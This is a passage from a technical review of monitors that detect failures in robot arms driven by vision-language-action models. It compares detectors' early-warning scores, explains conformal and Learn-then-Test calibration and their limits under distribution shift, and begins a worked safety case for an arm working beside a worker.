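|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
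| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

SAFE lost little accuracy on unseen tasks, which suggests that the activations have something in common when different tasks fail. But these AUROCs ignore timing, because they use the highest score in the whole rollout. In one example from a real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen, and in another, after an object had slipped out of the gripper. The researchers marked failure times by hand and concluded that the detector might give advance warning, but they compared average times and did not count how often the alarm came before the failure.

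### Training on the moments before a mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues designed their detector, VLA-TuG, to give earlier warnings. Suppose an arm misses a cup at 5 seconds and gropes around until the attempt ends at 20 seconds. Three-quarters of SAFE's failure examples from this attempt would show an arm that has already missed. VLA-TuG trains only on the first 5 seconds, which it labels as failure. It leaves out the later moments instead of labelling them as successes, because they still show a failed attempt.

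Measuring whether a failure was caught in time requires knowing when each failed rollout started to go wrong. A language model estimated this time from the whole video, then chose a single frame using a slowed-down clip around that moment. Labelling cost about one cent per failed rollout. The public dataset contains 3,180 simulated rollouts, and the researchers also tested the detector on their rollouts with a real robot arm.

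To check whether the labels made a difference, they trained the same network with four labelling schemes. For skills that were absent from the training data, such as pushing a button, the early-detection scores were as follows (higher is better):

| Moments of a failed rollout labelled as failure | Score on unseen skills |
|---|---|
| Everything up to the onset | 39.0 |
| Only the last 2.4 seconds before the onset | 25.5 |
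| The whole rollout, as in SAFE | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before the onset and everything after it | 17.0 |

Ignoring what happens after the onset clearly helped here. On the smaller LIBERO test with π0.5, the whole-rollout labels did slightly better on unseen tasks, but results varied too much between runs to show a real difference.

It is less clear why labelling everything up to the onset works better than labelling only the last 2.4 seconds, since the start of a failed attempt often looks normal. The detector may learn to recognise scenes in which the robot tends to fail. For the LIBERO test, the researchers blocked part of the camera's view in half of the rollouts to produce enough failures. A detector could score well there by raising an alarm whenever the view is blocked, before the robot has done anything wrong. Such a warning could still be useful, but it would not show that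 the detector can recognise a developing mistake. Comparing VLA-TuG with a detector that uses only the first image would show how much of VLA-TuG's score comes from the scene.

### What the early-detection score means

To calculate the score, Podolinsky and colleagues vary the alarm threshold and plot the early detection rate against the false-alarm rate. They take the area under this curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, because they consider a detector with more false alarms impractical. Then they divide the area by 0.4, its largest possible value, and express the result as a percentage.

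If a detector's early detection rate always equalled its false-alarm rate, the curve would be a diagonal line. The area under it would be 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.08, and the score would be 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%. A detector that raised alarms at random moments would usually score lower, because it could raise a false alarm at any time in a successful rollout but would have to catch a failure before its onset.

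A score of 39 means that the detector catches an average of 39% of failures by their onset, with equal weight given to all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The table shows the scores on unseen tasks.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent | SAFE, summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
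| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Real arm, GR00T-N1.7 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

VLA-TuG's advantage is largest for new skills. On the real arm, the advantage is too small to be meaningful because scores varied by 12 to 19 points between test splits. When the researchers moved every failure onset one second later, the recurrent version of SAFE overtook VLA-TuG on that arm, so the choice of onset matters at least as much there as the choice of detector.

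More importantly for a safety case, none of the detectors caught many real failures in time. A score of 25.8 is only slightly better than the diagonal line's 20. On tasks in its training data, VLA-TuG scored 47.6 on the real arm, so on average it still caught fewer than half of the failures in time. A canteen arm with one fixed task would be closer to this test on familiar tasks, and its developer should train the monitor on that task.

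For familiar tasks, the developer may not need a trained network. A detector based on Mahalanobis distances to earlier successes and failures scored 71.2 on the familiar skills in LIBERO-X, slightly above VLA-TuG's 67.8, but its score fell to 15.9 on new skills. A developer who uses the simpler method therefore needs to make sure nobody gives the robot a new kind of task.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure. The researchers merged rare types, which left seven in LIBERO-X. For new skills, the correct type was among the detector's top three predictions 56% of the time, compared with 43% for three random guesses. On unseen real-arm tasks, with five types, its top prediction was right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. These predictions are too unreliable to use for deciding whether an arm near a person should stop.

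### Images, activations and planned movements

A monitor could also use the camera images that enter the VLA or the movements it outputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor on the same 600 simulated rollouts of π0.5, half of which failed. The rollouts covered six tasks. For the unseen-task results, they trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations.

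| Monitor's input and method | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images: how unfamiliar they are | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Activations: how unfamiliar they are | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Activations: SAFE, summing version | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Activations: progress probe | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Movements: how much repeated samples differ | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Movements: how consistent successive plans are | 0.48 | 0.48 |

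The best monitors use activations, but using activations is not enough to make a monitor good. On unseen tasks, the detector that flags unfamiliar activations did no better than the one that flags unfamiliar images, probably because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot is doing it well. What a monitor learns to recognise seems to matter more than whether it uses activations or images.

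Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how early the alarms came. With thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts, the monitors had caught these shares of failures as the attempt went on:

| Share of the attempt completed | Progress probe | SAFE, recurrent | SAFE, summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 19% | 37% | 8% |
| 75% | 54% | 59% | 41% |
| 100% | 64% | 72% | 77% |

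The summing version of SAFE caught the most failures overall but the fewest by the halfway point. A developer who chose a monitor by its final detection rate would pick the slowest of the three. An alarm in the second half isn't necessarily late, though, because some failures only begin then.

In that test, the progress probe had the highest AUROC on unseen real-arm tasks, at 0.81. The detector of unfamiliar activations reached 0.69, the best image monitor 0.61 and the best movement monitor 0.59. But the test scored each moment separately and counted every moment before the failure as normal, so a warning two seconds in advance would lower a monitor's score. The test therefore favours monitors that recognise a failure after it has happened.

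The results for training on all six real tasks don't clearly show whether the progress probe or unfamiliar activations score higher. Bhardwaj and colleagues report averages of 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.69 for unfamiliar activations, but the plain averages of their six task results are 0.72 and 0.76, which reverses the order. They may have calculated the published figures by pooling all the moments. There are too few rollouts to be confident in either order.

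### Monitors with a built-in clock

As with the OpenVLA probe, part of a monitor's accuracy can come from elapsed time, because failed attempts often last longer. Suppose successful attempts take 20 seconds and failed ones run to a 40-second limit. A broken progress probe that always reported half the task remaining would give a score of 0.5 at the end of a successful attempt, when the expected share remaining is 0. At the end of a failed attempt, the expected share would be 1 − 40/20 = −1, so the score would be 1.5. Each attempt's highest score would then separate failures from successes perfectly, even though the probe didn't track progress at all.

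The summing version of SAFE has a similar weakness, because its total keeps growing as long as the rollout lasts. But the same kind of probe did worse on PaliGemma's activations, so the progress probe tracks more than elapsed time.

### A monitor of planned movements

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that a monitor doesn't need activations. Their detector uses two measurements of the movements a VLA plans.

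The first measurement is how much the VLA's plan changes from one update to the next. Many VLAs plan more actions than the robot carries out before the next plan, so successive plans overlap. If the old plan put the gripper at heights of 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three steps, and the new one puts it at 10, 15 and 20, the differences are 0, 3 and 6. The detector averages their squares, which gives 15. The second measurement is the overall size of the planned movements, since large corrections often come before a failure. A small recurrent network combines both measurements with the elapsed time and a numerical summary of the instruction.

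Huang and colleagues tested for early warning by calculating AUROCs from the first quarter of each rollout. ActProbe did better than SAFE on unseen tasks with all four combinations of VLA and simulator.

| VLA and simulator | ActProbe | SAFE, recurrent | SAFE, summing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
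| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Using only the first quarter of each rollout was sensible. In a related experiment with OpenVLA on unseen tasks, ActProbe's AUROC was 0.73 for the first quarter but 0.99 for the whole rollout. Much of that increase may come from elapsed time, which is one of ActProbe's inputs.

When the researchers also gave the detector the gripper's position and speed, its early AUROC on unseen tasks fell from 0.73 to 0.69 for GR00T and from 0.73 to 0.63 for OpenVLA. The extra measurements probably made it easier for the detector to memorise the training tasks.

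The real-robot results are much weaker. Huang and colleagues recorded 24 attempts by a humanoid robot to pick up a pear or a milk carton, then ran the detectors on the recordings. ActProbe was right in 11 attempts, meaning that it raised an alarm when the robot failed or stayed silent when it succeeded. SAFE was right in 5. The better of two trivial monitors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, would have been right in at least 12, yet Huang and colleagues present these results as successful transfer from simulation. They had trained the detectors and set their thresholds entirely on simulated rollouts of a different robot, which a developer should avoid.

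### Why the two studies disagree

Podolinsky and colleagues also tested ActProbe, which scored below both versions of SAFE in every simulated test. It scored 13.6 on new skills. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

Studies define "early" differently. In LIBERO-X, attempts could last 60 seconds, and in 37% of the failures the robot went for the wrong object. That mistake became apparent after 5.8 seconds on average. Huang and colleagues would count an alarm at 10 seconds as early because it falls in the first quarter of the 60 seconds, but Podolinsky and colleagues would count it as late.

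Wrong-object failures may also be hard to detect from movements, because an arm can reach smoothly for the wrong cup. Such failures made up less than 2% of the total in the two LIBERO tests, and ActProbe did better there, scoring 26.7 and 30.1 on unseen tasks. SAFE still beat it in those tests, so wrong-object failures can't fully explain the gap between them.

The studies also used different versions of SAFE. Huang and colleagues ran its published code with the default settings. Podolinsky and colleagues rewrote it and gave it the same activations as VLA-TuG, which come from the language backbone rather than the layer just before the actions. They tried 12 settings for SAFE but trained ActProbe with its published settings. SAFE may therefore have been at a disadvantage in Huang and colleagues' study, and ActProbe in Podolinsky and colleagues' study.

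No combination of VLA and simulator appears in both studies. Comparing the detectors would require running both on the same rollouts and applying both definitions of early detection. The real-arm results of Podolinsky and colleagues can't be used for this comparison, because the researchers did not save the planned movements that ActProbe needs.

### Different robots, different warning signs

The usefulness of a movement signal can depend on how the policy generates its actions. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned set of movements, Diffusion Policy refines random numbers into a movement, and ACT produces chunks of continuous actions. Gupta calls them VLAs, although they are smaller, older designs that don't need verbal instructions. The table shows how well three signals separated failed attempts from successful ones.

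| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often movements reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| How often a speed limit is exceeded | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Jerk detects failures well in VQ-BeT, which can jump between its stored movements, but not in the smoother Diffusion Policy. A developer who replaced VQ-BeT with Diffusion Policy and kept a jerk monitor would lose most of the monitor's ability to detect failures. Direction reversals worked best for all three policies, so the results don't show that every policy needs its own monitor. ACT's figures are harder to compare with the others' because it did a different task with 14 joints. Gupta measured these signals over whole attempts, so the AUROCs don't indicate how early a monitor could warn of a failure.

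Exceeding a speed limit was a poor sign of task failure, and Gupta criticises developers for relying on it. The criticism is fair if they want to know whether the robot will finish its task. It doesn't apply to the verified speed limit in the canteen, which is meant to protect people whether or not the task succeeds.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a signal from inside the model with one from its outputs. The internal signal is the Mahalanobis distance between the last layer's activations and those from the training data. The output signal is the disagreement between overlapping plans, divided by the range of the planned movement because a small disagreement matters more when the arm is moving slowly and precisely. The monitor raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold, and it needs no examples of failure.

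They tested it with two VLAs on six real tasks each and scored it on a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. The movement signal alone scored higher than the activation signal in seven of the twelve cases, lower in three and the same in two. It worked best when the robot made jerky movements. The activation signal often detected failures earlier and was better at recognising a robot that kept repeating the same attempt.

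Combining the movement and activation signals was less risky than choosing one in advance, but it was not always better than using the best single signal. With π0.5 on a kitchen task, the movement signal scored 0.99, the activation signal 0.62 and the combination 0.74. If one signal is unreliable, a monitor that responds to either will also raise that signal's false alarms.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both signals can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, and that a robot working near people can't rely on this monitor alone for safety. The same caution applies to the other detectors in this section. Combining activations with planned movements doesn't remove shared causes of failure, such as a smeared lens.

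It remains unclear whether activations are generally better than planned movements for detecting failures. In most of these comparisons, the researchers' own new detector did best overall, and the researchers also chose the tasks, the measure and the settings of the competing methods. Movement signals may still work when the robot's model is changed, which is a practical advantage. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and applied it to π0.5 without retraining. Its early AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the type of task, which is better than guessing but not good enough to skip retraining.

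### Finding the moment of failure automatically

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that doesn't need failure onsets to be marked. It learns from the same whole-rollout labels as SAFE, but it doesn't treat every moment of a failed rollout as a failure. Training pushes the highest score in a failed rollout clearly above the highest score in a successful one. Within a failed rollout, it also pushes the average score after the score's sharpest rise clearly above the average before it. The network therefore has to learn for itself which moments distinguish failures from successes.

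On a real arm controlled by π0.5, Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. On two groups of unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek reached 91% and 97%, compared with 80% and 88% for the summing version of SAFE. Hide-and-Seek's scores are the best real-robot results in this section, but an alarm at any point in a failed rollout counts as a detection. On a second measure that penalizes late alarms, Hide-and-Seek scored 80% and 88%.

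Park and colleagues report that the alarms come close to the failure onset. That may be too late to prevent the failure, and their second rule could delay warnings because it rewards low scores before the sharpest rise. VLA-TuG's training instead rewards high scores from the start of a failed rollout. In tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, the worst labelling scheme treated most of the time before the onset as normal and everything after it as failure. Hide-and-Seek might therefore detect failures well but be less useful for preventing them. Testing both detectors with the same marked onsets would show whether this is true.

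### A missed mushroom and a dropped glass

Even the early detection rate doesn't show how many accidents a monitor could prevent. It counts an alarm at the moment of the mistake as early, although the canteen arm needs time to set a glass down. For other hazards it is too strict, since an alarm ten seconds after a robot leaves plastic on a hot stove could still prevent a fire. A safety case needs the time between the alarm and the harm, but these studies at best measure the time between the alarm and the first visible mistake.

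The labels also record task failure, mostly in simulation, rather than damage or injury. On the real arm used by Podolinsky and colleagues, a detector that caught every failed grasp and nothing else would detect 57% of failures but miss every dropped glass.

About 24 of the 254 failures involved objects that the robot knocked over, pushed away or dropped, which is the failure type closest to a dropped glass. Even if a monitor had caught all 24 in time, a developer could claim with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 88% of such failures. The canteen required 95%, and showing that at the same confidence would take at least 59 dangerous slips, all caught in time.

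## Do statistical guarantees hold once the robot is in use?

A monitor's detection rate describes only the attempts in one test. Calibration methods can turn test results into a statistical guarantee about later attempts, and several monitors for VLAs offer such a guarantee. A developer needs to know what the guarantee covers before using it in a safety case.

### A threshold from 20 scores

The most common method is conformal calibration. The developer runs the trained monitor on new successful rollouts and notes the highest score in each. Suppose the canteen arm completes 20 tasks with these highest scores, in order:

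0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.21, 0.23, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.34, 0.37, 0.41, 0.44, 0.48, 0.53, 0.59, 0.66, 0.78

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to pick the threshold. For n scores and a false-alarm rate of at most α, it is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

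With 20 scores and a limit of 10%, this gives 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, so k is 19 and the threshold is 0.66. The monitor raises an alarm at any higher score.

If the next successful task is like the first 20, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when all the scores are ranked. Only the top two places are above 0.66, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or about 9.5%. This calculation holds for any score, so a monitor that produced random numbers would also stay within the false alarm limit, but it would catch only about 10% of failures.

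Developers can limit misses by calibrating on failures in the same way. Luo, Zhao and colleagues did this for a driver warning system and a robot gripper in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). With N recorded failures, the lowest miss rate a developer can enforce is 1/(N + 1), according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). So 99 failures are enough for a 1% miss rate, although the threshold may have to be so low that false alarms become very common.

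### An average over many monitors

The 9.5% is an average over all the sets of 20 tasks that the developer might have recorded. Once the threshold is fixed at 0.66, the monitor has one true false-alarm rate, which may be higher. According to a formula in Angelopoulos and Bates's introduction, the true rate exceeds 10% for about 39% of calibration sets with 20 scores, and exceeds 20% for about 7%. They recommend around 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps the true rate between 8% and 12%.

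Similarly, a threshold based on 99 failures misses at most 1% of failures on average, but about 37% of such thresholds have a true miss rate above 1%. A safety case concerns one particular monitor, so this average is weaker support than it first appears.

Luo and colleagues argue that most drivers can rely on such a guarantee because they never face more than one collision, so they mainly care about the chance of a warning in that one case. A company with a large fleet also has to worry about missed warnings that occur together. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between misses in two driving datasets, but a canteen that washes all its glasses at once could easily get several misses in one shift.

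A monitor could also stay within a 10% miss limit while missing every slip of a wet glass, if those made up 10% of slips. Developers can calibrate separately for wet and dry glasses, but they then need enough data for each.

### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, propose a method that can limit several error rates at once and gives a stated confidence in the chosen threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues used it to calibrate their detector, VLA-TuG:

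1. Choose the targets, such as at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the false alarms and early detections in the calibration rollouts.
3. For each target, calculate how likely such a good count would be if the true rate only just missed the target.
4. Accept the threshold if both probabilities are small enough.
5. Use the accepted threshold with the most early detections. If there is none, don't certify the monitor.

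Suppose the developer has 80 successes and 100 failures, and a threshold gives false alarms on 6 of the successes and early detections on 50 of the failures. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of 6 or fewer false alarms would be 0.18%. If the true early detection rate were 35%, the chance of 50 or more early detections would be 0.15%.

Podolinsky and colleagues accept a 10% risk of certifying a bad threshold. They search from 40 starting points, so each is allowed a fortieth of that risk, or 0.25%. The example passes, but with 7 false alarms the first probability would be 0.53% and the threshold would fail. To certify a limit of 20%, the developer therefore needs a measured false alarm rate of 7.5% or less. Much of this strictness comes from the search, since the threshold would have passed with up to 10 false alarms if the developer had used separate data to choose a single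 starting point.

The result holds with 90% confidence for the monitor the developer will install, but only if the calibration rollouts are independent of one another and come from the same conditions as later use.

### A new kitchen or a retrained policy

Conformal calibration assumes only exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration cases with later cases would not change their joint distribution. Under this assumption, if someone shuffled the 20 calibration scores with one score recorded while the robot is in use, nobody could pick out the new score except by luck.

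This may no longer be true in a new kitchen. Suppose the lighting adds 0.2 to the score of every successful task. Five of the 20 scores would then be above 0.66, and the false-alarm rate would be about 25% instead of 10%. If the lighting instead lowered the scores of failed tasks, the monitor would miss more failures.

Retraining the VLA can also shift the scores, even in the same kitchen, because it changes the activations. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift among the causes of slower changes, and suggests refitting the thresholds during long-term use.

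The calibration data can also be unsuitable from the start. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that an attempt to enlarge the calibration set significantly increased false alarms. It explains that a policy makes larger errors in situations its own actions lead to, so the monitor flagged successful attempts as failures. The paper also warns against calibrating on attempts that succeed but include unwanted behaviour. If the robot damages a box during such an attempt, the monitor may later treat that kind of damage as normal.

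Some researchers limit their claims accordingly. The guarantee in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers only successful rollouts in familiar conditions. The guarantee in *SentryVLA* (2026) applies to a single proposed action rather than a whole attempt, and the paper makes no formal claim for changed conditions or physical robots.

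### Fourteen runs with VLA-TuG

Podolinsky and colleagues tested how far the calibration of VLA-TuG carries over to unseen tasks. They did 14 simulated runs, each calibrated on 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs.

| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Limit held on unseen tasks | Early target held on unseen tasks |
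|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On familiar tasks, the false-alarm limit and the early-detection target both held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. The guarantee doesn't cover unseen tasks, so these figures describe only this experiment. They also come from fewer than 14 different sets of unseen tasks, because some runs shared a set.

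The targets are low. To certify that the monitor catches 65% of failures early, the developer has to accept false alarms in up to half of successful tasks. On the real arm, each run had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, too few for Podolinsky and colleagues to certify useful targets.

The paper compares Learn-then-Test with two conformal methods. Both always return a threshold at these limits, and neither limits misses. The first uses each rollout's highest score, as in the canteen example. The second, from *SAFE*, uses a threshold that changes during the task. On familiar tasks, the first kept to the false-alarm limit in 57% to 71% of runs and the second in 50% to 79%. On unseen tasks, they did so in 50% and 36% of runs at the 10% limit, 14% and 29% at the 15% limit, and 21% each at the 20% limit. At higher limits, neither kept to the limit in more than 7% of runs. The paper's abstract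 gives 21% as the best result for the baselines, which omits the better results at the 10% and 15% limits.

The results on familiar tasks are only weak evidence against conformal calibration. With 80 successes and a limit of 10%, theory predicts that the true false-alarm rate will exceed the limit about 45% of the time. The guarantee applies to the average rate, and the first method met it, averaging 9.3% at the 10% limit and 19.2% at the 20% limit.

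Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage on unseen tasks probably comes from its safety margin. With a limit of 20%, its certified monitors had a false-alarm rate of 15.5% on unseen tasks and caught 37% of failures early. The first conformal method had almost the same rates, 15.6% and 35%, with a limit of 10%. The results for Learn-then-Test also leave out the runs it didn't certify, which makes the comparison uneven. A fairer test would compare the methods on the same runs, with thresholds that give equal false-alarm rates on familiar tasks.

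### How many alarms are real

Even if both error rates hold in use, the share of alarms that are real still depends on how often the robot fails:

share of real alarms = failure rate × detection rate / (failure rate × detection rate + success rate × false-alarm rate)

The table applies this to 10,000 tasks with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | 5% of tasks fail | 1% of tasks fail |
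|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 400 of 500 failures | 80 of 100 failures |
| False alarms | 950 of 9,500 successes | 990 of 9,900 successes |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 30% | about 7% |

*SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence 1−α". If the limit α is 10%, a reader could easily take this to mean that 90% of alarms are real, but the guarantee doesn't imply that.

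Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to calculate, from their certified targets, the minimum share of alarms that are real. They get 58% to 71%, but about 58% of the rollouts in their benchmark failed. At the lowest certified targets, 15% false alarms and 15% early detection, the minimum equals the failure rate, so an alarm isn't guaranteed to provide any information. With targets of 20% false alarms and 35% early detection, the minimum is 71% in the benchmark but would be only about 8% in a canteen where 5% of tasks fail.

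A high share of false alarms matters less if the robot can respond with little disruption, for instance by pausing for a second. But if every alarm stops the arm until a person comes, 95 false alarms in a day of 500 tasks would probably lead someone to switch the monitor off.

### Three hundred failures without a miss

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the monitor misses at most 1% of dangerous slips. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching n independent slips in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the developer needs about 300 slips without a miss to support the claim with 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, the developer needs about 470 slips in total.

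This is three times the 99 failures that conformal calibration needs for the same miss rate, because the claim is now about one particular monitor. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the requirement only to 459 failures, but lowering the miss rate to 0.1% instead increases it to about 3,000. VLA-TuG's calibration sets had at most 120 failures. Even if a monitor had caught all 120, a developer could claim with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than 2.5% of failures.

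If 5% of the canteen's 500 daily tasks failed, collecting 300 failures would take 12 days. But most failures are harmless. If only one task in 10,000 included a slip that could injure someone, collecting 300 such slips would take over 16 years. The developer could stage slips instead, but would have to show that they resemble real ones. The slips must also be independent, and 300 slips with one wet glass on one afternoon may provide little evidence about other glasses.

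The required miss rate depends on how often the danger arises. Performance level d is associated with one dangerous failure per million hours. If the arm had a dangerous slip every 1,000 hours, the monitor could miss no more than one slip in 1,000 to meet that target. Certified early detection of 35% to 65% is far below the 99.9% this would require. It might still justify modest credit for the monitor as a supporting measure on familiar tasks, if the robot responds safely to the alarms.

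### Recalibration

One reply is that the operator can adjust the threshold as conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this without assuming exchangeability. Their method replaces the fixed α in the threshold formula with a setting that changes after every case:

new setting = old setting + γ × (target − error)

For a monitor's false alarms, the error is 1 if a successful task had an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and their step size γ of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the setting from 10% to 9.55%, which tends to raise the threshold. Each success without an alarm raises the setting by 0.05 percentage points.

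Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target however conditions change. In the canteen, the average would be within one percentage point of 10% after at most about 18,100 successful tasks, or 38 days. Their tests on share prices suggest that the method often adapts well in practice. But the guarantee covers a long-run average, so later good weeks can offset a bad week in one kitchen.

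The method also needs the true outcome of each case. If the arm stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the task would have succeeded. Controlling the miss rate requires data from failures, which the operator has to wait for. With a target miss rate of 1% and 25 failures a day, the same guarantee takes more than two years to come within one percentage point of the target, and some of the misses during that time could cause injuries.

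Adjusting the threshold only to control false alarms can be dangerous. If a new kitchen raises all scores, the method raises the threshold until false alarms are rare again, and the monitor may miss more failures. If the setting falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor raises no alarms until it recovers.

Newer methods solve only part of this. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts faster by also updating old calibration results, but its guarantee is still a long-run guarantee. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) does not need true outcomes, and its measure of success is how much recalibration narrows the gap between the target and actual rates.

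Developers can also prepare for expected changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a SAFE-style monitor using additional rollouts with added distracting objects or reworded instructions. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real arm in changed conditions, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. However, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73 and 0.77 respectively, so only the π0-FAST result is better. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

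More modestly, the scores can help detect when the calibration no longer applies. Gupta's monitoring toolkit does this by keeping a running total. For the canteen monitor, the total would rise by 0.95 whenever a task's score fell in the range of the most extreme 5% of calibration scores, and fall by 0.05 otherwise, but never below zero. If extreme scores became five times as common, the total would pass a limit of 10 after about 50 tasks, and the operator could then stop relying on the guarantee. The operator can run this check without knowing the tasks' true outcomes, but it could easily miss a change that affects only the rare failures.

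### Declining to certify

Podolinsky and colleagues see it as an advantage that Learn-then-Test sometimes certifies nothing. It did not certify 4 to 7 of the 14 runs at limits of 15% to 50%, and it certified none at 10%. A conformal method would have returned a threshold in every run. When Learn-then-Test certifies nothing, the developer learns before installation that the monitor can't support the claim, and can collect more data, lower the targets or add a physical guard.

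The certification decision protects against weak evidence but not against later changes, because it uses only the calibration data. A certificate issued for one kitchen therefore stays the same after the robot moves to another. With the 20% and 35% targets, three of the seven certified monitors missed their early-detection target on unseen tasks.

Developers also have to avoid repeating the certification until the monitor passes. Each attempt can carry a 10% risk of certifying a bad threshold, so the risk of certifying at least one could reach 52% after seven independent attempts. The safety case should therefore report every attempt, including failed ones.

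### Narrower operating conditions

The most convincing reply is to use the robot only where the calibration data apply. The canteen could limit the arm to one kitchen, approved types of glass, fixed lighting and one version of the VLA. The developer would calibrate on a random sample of real tasks from that kitchen, and ordinary software could check the version number and light level before each shift. VLA-TuG's certified targets all held on familiar tasks, which gives this approach some support, but those tests were in simulation.

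The restriction removes much of a VLA's appeal, since the arm could no longer take on a new task on request. It also doesn't reduce the number of failures needed. A separate 1% claim for each of four combinations of glass and rack would take about 1,200 slips, with none missed.

Keeping the VLA frozen for long is hard because developers will want to install improvements, and each one may require new evidence. If an update cut the failure rate from 5% to 1%, collecting 300 failures of any kind would take 60 days instead of 12.

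## From alarm to safe state: a worked argument for a robot arm

Suppose a VLA-driven arm sorts metal parts from a tray into bins while a worker packs boxes at the same bench. It does 60 tasks an hour. In 1 task out of 10,000, the policy makes a hazardous error, meaning a movement that would injure the worker if nothing intervened. An internal monitor raises an alarm in time for 60% of these errors and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful tasks. All figures for this arm are illustrative unless a source is named.

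### The claims and their weak points

The top claim is that the arm, while sorting approved parts at this bench, injures the worker less than once in a million hours. This rate matches the upper limit of performance level d. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 10218 now requires this level for the safety functions of all but very light, slow robots. The top claim also covers wrong decisions by the policy, which the performance level does not.

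An injury can happen if nothing stops a hazardous error in time, or if the stop itself does harm. The developer therefore has to support five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence (illustrative) | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The policy makes a hazardous error in at most 1 of 10,000 tasks. | 30,000 supervised tasks without one | The worker kept unusually still during the tests. |
| The monitor gives a timely alarm for at least 60% of these errors. | Timely alarms for 135 of 200 staged errors | Staged errors may be easier to detect than real ones. |
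| The arm stops within 0.3 seconds of an alarm. | Brake tests at full speed, load and reach | Brakes wear, and someone may approve heavier parts. |
| The stopped arm harms nobody. | Tests with held parts, trapped dummy hands and power cuts | The arm may stop in a position that nobody tested. |
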